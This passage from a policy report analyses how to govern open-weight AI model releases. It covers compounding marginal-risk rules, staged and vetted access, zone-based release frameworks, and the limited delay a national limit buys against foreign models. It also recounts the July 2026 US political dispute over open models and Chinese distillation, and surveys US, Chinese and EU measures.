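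Suppose the threshold is a score of 100 and a developer publishes a model that scores 90. If each improvement raises the score by 5%, the third takes it to 104.2. To allow for five such improvements, the developer could only release models that score about 78 or less. Nobody knows how many improvements to expect, so any safety margin involves some guesswork, and a wide margin would mean withholding many models that never become dangerous.

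Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever the training data, architecture or available tools change materially. After a bad result, the developer of a closed model can add a filter or withdraw the service, but if the model is open, the result is mainly useful for helping everyone else prepare and giving the developer reason to be more careful with the next model.

### Comparing a release with what already exists

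A rule could also follow the marginal-risk method and permit any release that adds little to what people can already get. But each release raises the baseline for the next, so such a rule doesn't limit the total risk.

Suppose a rule allows each release to increase the existing risk by up to 10%. Five releases could then increase it by as much as 61% in total, because 1.1⁵ is about 1.61.

| Release | Added to the risk just before it | Added since the start |
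|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 10% | 21% |
| Third | 10% | 33% |
| Fourth | 10% | 46% |
| Fifth | 10% | 61% |

After eight releases, the risk would be more than double the original, even though each developer had followed the rule. Several companies publish strong models every few months, so this could take little more than a year.

A regulator could stop this by measuring every release against the risk on a fixed date. If it allowed a total increase of 50%, the first four developers could publish and the fifth couldn't, even though its model raised the risk by no more in percentage terms than theirs. Companies would then have a reason to rush out their models before the allowance ran out. The regulator would also have to adjust the limit as defences improved, and it couldn't stop foreign releases from using up the allowance.

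Tse and colleagues propose looser oversight for open models well below the best closed ones, standard tests for those that match them, and the most intensive review for those that exceed them. This has a similar weakness, because open models that always trailed the best closed ones by half a year would always qualify for the lightest oversight, even after both kinds had become extremely dangerous. They partly address this by adding absolute limits, which they call red lines, and by asking developers to review periodically whether a series of releases has raised the total risk too far.

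### Releasing in stages

A developer can delay the decision by giving access to a few people first and more people later. Zhipu did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, Zhipu first let approved security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened the API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Since Zhipu helped write the framework, this is partly the company's account of its own conduct.

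Staged release gives testers time to find problems and lets companies use the new model to fix their software before criminals can download the weights. But a few hundred testers won't try everything that millions of users will, and the last stage is as irreversible as an immediate release. A developer still needs one of the other three methods to decide whether to take that last step.

A developer could let only approved researchers download the weights. Özcan and colleagues compare this to UK Biobank, which shares health data with vetted scientists. But one careless or dishonest recipient could make the weights public. If 100 institutions each had an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. Özcan and colleagues also suggest letting researchers work with a model in a protected environment without receiving the file. This is safer, but it leaves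 the developer in control, which many people want open weights to avoid.

### Two proposals that combine the methods

Özcan and colleagues published *Beyond the Binary* in July 2025 for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show it is safe. Most models would stay fully open. Models that exceed a danger threshold but are useful to science would go only to approved researchers, and some future models might be too dangerous to release openly in any form.

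Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds together with specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. Özcan and colleagues show why specialists are needed by comparing two reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies looked mainly at specialised design tools and saw less urgency, while the RAND Corporation looked at general language models and saw more urgency. Both thought an attacker still needed considerable expertise. A threshold based on only one of these reports could leave out the danger studied in the other.

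They don't want to rely on licences to prevent misuse. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

The November 2026 framework gives developers a more detailed procedure. They consider four things together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after modification, and how well society could withstand the harm. They then place the release in one of three zones.

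| Zone | Judgement | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even for modified versions | Publishes the weights, with documentation and follow-up |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with extra measures | Releases in stages, limits access to approved users, or offers an API while it evaluates the weights |
| Red | Risk is unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release |

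One advantage of the procedure over a fixed limit on computation is that it accounts for society's defences. A model that is red today could become yellow once more hospitals have secured their computers or more DNA suppliers screen orders. But developers use overall judgement rather than a formula, so two companies could put the same model in different zones, and each has a commercial reason to prefer green. If a released model later turns out to be red, its developer can only help others defend against it.

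Neither proposal sets an exact limit on biological or hacking ability. Özcan and colleagues leave that to standards that didn't yet exist in 2025. Tse and colleagues take their red lines from an earlier framework for all advanced models and say that open models need a wider margin, but don't specify how much wider.

### How much time does a national limit gain?

A country can control its own developers, but people there can still download weights published in other countries. Suppose American closed models reach a dangerous level in January and open models elsewhere trail by four months, Epoch's average estimate for early 2026. If the United States forbids its developers to publish weights at that level, people everywhere can still download an equally dangerous foreign model in May.

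The limit gains the full four months only if an American company would otherwise have published the weights immediately. Suppose the first American developer would have published after time *h* without the limit, and the first foreign developer publishes after time *f*. The limit then gains *f* − *h*, or nothing if *h* is larger than *f*.

| When an American company would have published | When a foreign company publishes | Time gained by an American limit |
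|---|---|---|
| Immediately | After 4 months | 4 months |
| After 2 months | After 4 months | 2 months |
| After 6 months | After 4 months | None |

Amazon's Ergo fits the last row because it trailed the closed frontier by more than the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro did. To the extent that those general scores reflect dangerous abilities, keeping Ergo's weights private would have delayed nothing.

A limit is much more effective if developers in other countries follow it too. In the July statement Anthropic published, Amodei writes that safety testing would have to be global to work, and that "even the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] would need to be on board". He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because preventing them is also in China's interest.

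Governments can also try to lengthen the lag. The report in The Business Times suggests that November's chip rule could do this by slowing Moonshot's releases. But chip controls would slow harmless Chinese models as much as dangerous ones.

Even a four-month delay could be useful. Software companies could use a closed model in that time to find and fix many of the flaws in their software. The delay would help much less in biology, where defences take far longer to build.

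### The dispute of July 2026

These arguments became a political dispute after Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the American government might ban the most advanced Chinese models. In 2025, officials had considered several measures, including putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a government licence. Another proposal would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who wanted to avoid stifling innovation had blocked these plans, but some of those officials had since left.

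David Sacks blamed the closed laboratories, writing in a post on 19 July that they wanted "the government to eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models.

The administration then directed its criticism at distillation instead of openness. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable 5 but praised open models and ordinary distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Moonshot denied the accusation. Just Security quotes Lambert's view that Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher" because of the timing. Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks in total when K3 came out.

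On 23 July, nearly 200 start-ups asked the White House not to restrict open models. An open letter followed the next day from 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Palantir, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. According to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter in his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views.

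The signatories didn't mention China or Moonshot. They argued that America's lead depends on many organisations using and adapting AI, and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and to use targeted rules against unlawful copying. They also had something to gain. Shepard (2026) points out that wider use of open models could increase Nvidia's chip sales.

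By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX. OpenAI's signature may not mean much, since it was reportedly still lobbying against open weights after it signed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* also describes both companies warning policymakers about powerful open models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness" but a reason for a national framework to evaluate new models.

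### Amodei's reply and the charge of self-interest

Amodei replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

He gave two reasons why banning American companies from using Chinese models wouldn't help. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for war or repression. It could do that with a secret model, so whether it publishes the weights makes no difference. His second fear is misuse by hackers or terrorists, who "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses" and would ignore the ban.

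Amodei instead asked for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks tests should be used to find out whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the risk. The same capability threshold would apply to open and closed models, but he doesn't say what it should be.

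Critics said that Anthropic was using safety to protect its business. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The real AI doomsday scenario?* points out that Anthropic was seeking a stock-market valuation of nearly $1 trillion, and claims that Amodei would send open models to "software jail". That misstates his position, since he opposes a ban and wants to exempt less capable models. Just Security argues more carefully that a policy against distillation could let the government approve American and European open models while banning Chinese ones on unproven accusations, which would indirectly remove Anthropic's main open competitors.

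Amodei answers that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". The policies he supports are easier to judge than his motives, which nobody can check. Mandatory tests would apply to Claude too. Axios reports that Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts safety bill that required independent tests every six months and allowed the state to fine companies. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. The Decoder reports that Amodei has also warned about his own company's models, and that those warnings helped prompt the government's order against them.

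Still, the policies would affect companies unequally. Large companies can pay for tests more easily than small ones, and a fair test would probably restrict open models sooner because people can remove their safeguards. Action against distillation would benefit Anthropic directly. Amodei's interest is a good reason to have someone other than Anthropic set the threshold and run the tests, but it doesn't show that a threshold is unnecessary. Nvidia's and Meta's arguments against restrictions call for the same caution.

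Amodei did sign a different open letter, published on 28 July. In it, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on ways to deliberately pace automated AI development (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Slowing the development of frontier closed models could also delay dangerous open models, to the extent that open-model developers learn from the closed ones.

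### What governments have done since

In early August, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies can submit closed models for government review, and that the unpublished text states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. This is almost the reverse of the threshold view, because the government can review closed models, which their developers could later withdraw, but not open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

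By mid-October, the US government hadn't put Chinese model developers on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Zhou describes a combination of procurement bans, support for American open models, and technical defences by companies. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing a conversation's history in ways that could help them extract Claude's reasoning. In November, House committee chairs called for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, but not in the whole economy.

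*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can work only at certain chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The 19 November rule on overseas data centres targets one of these chokepoints, the supply of chips for training.

China requires developers to submit both open and closed models to its internet regulator before offering them to the public there. The review focuses on political and other content rather than dangerous abilities. Tse and colleagues report that a Chinese standards body, TC260, has recommended that open-model developers work more closely with the open-source community on disclosing risks and defining prohibited uses.

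In the European Union, developers of the largest open models have the same testing duties as closed developers, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet them. Because developers can't easily monitor open models after release, the code emphasises safeguards and documentation beforehand. None of these American, Chinese or European measures sets a level of dangerous ability above which a developer may not publish weights.
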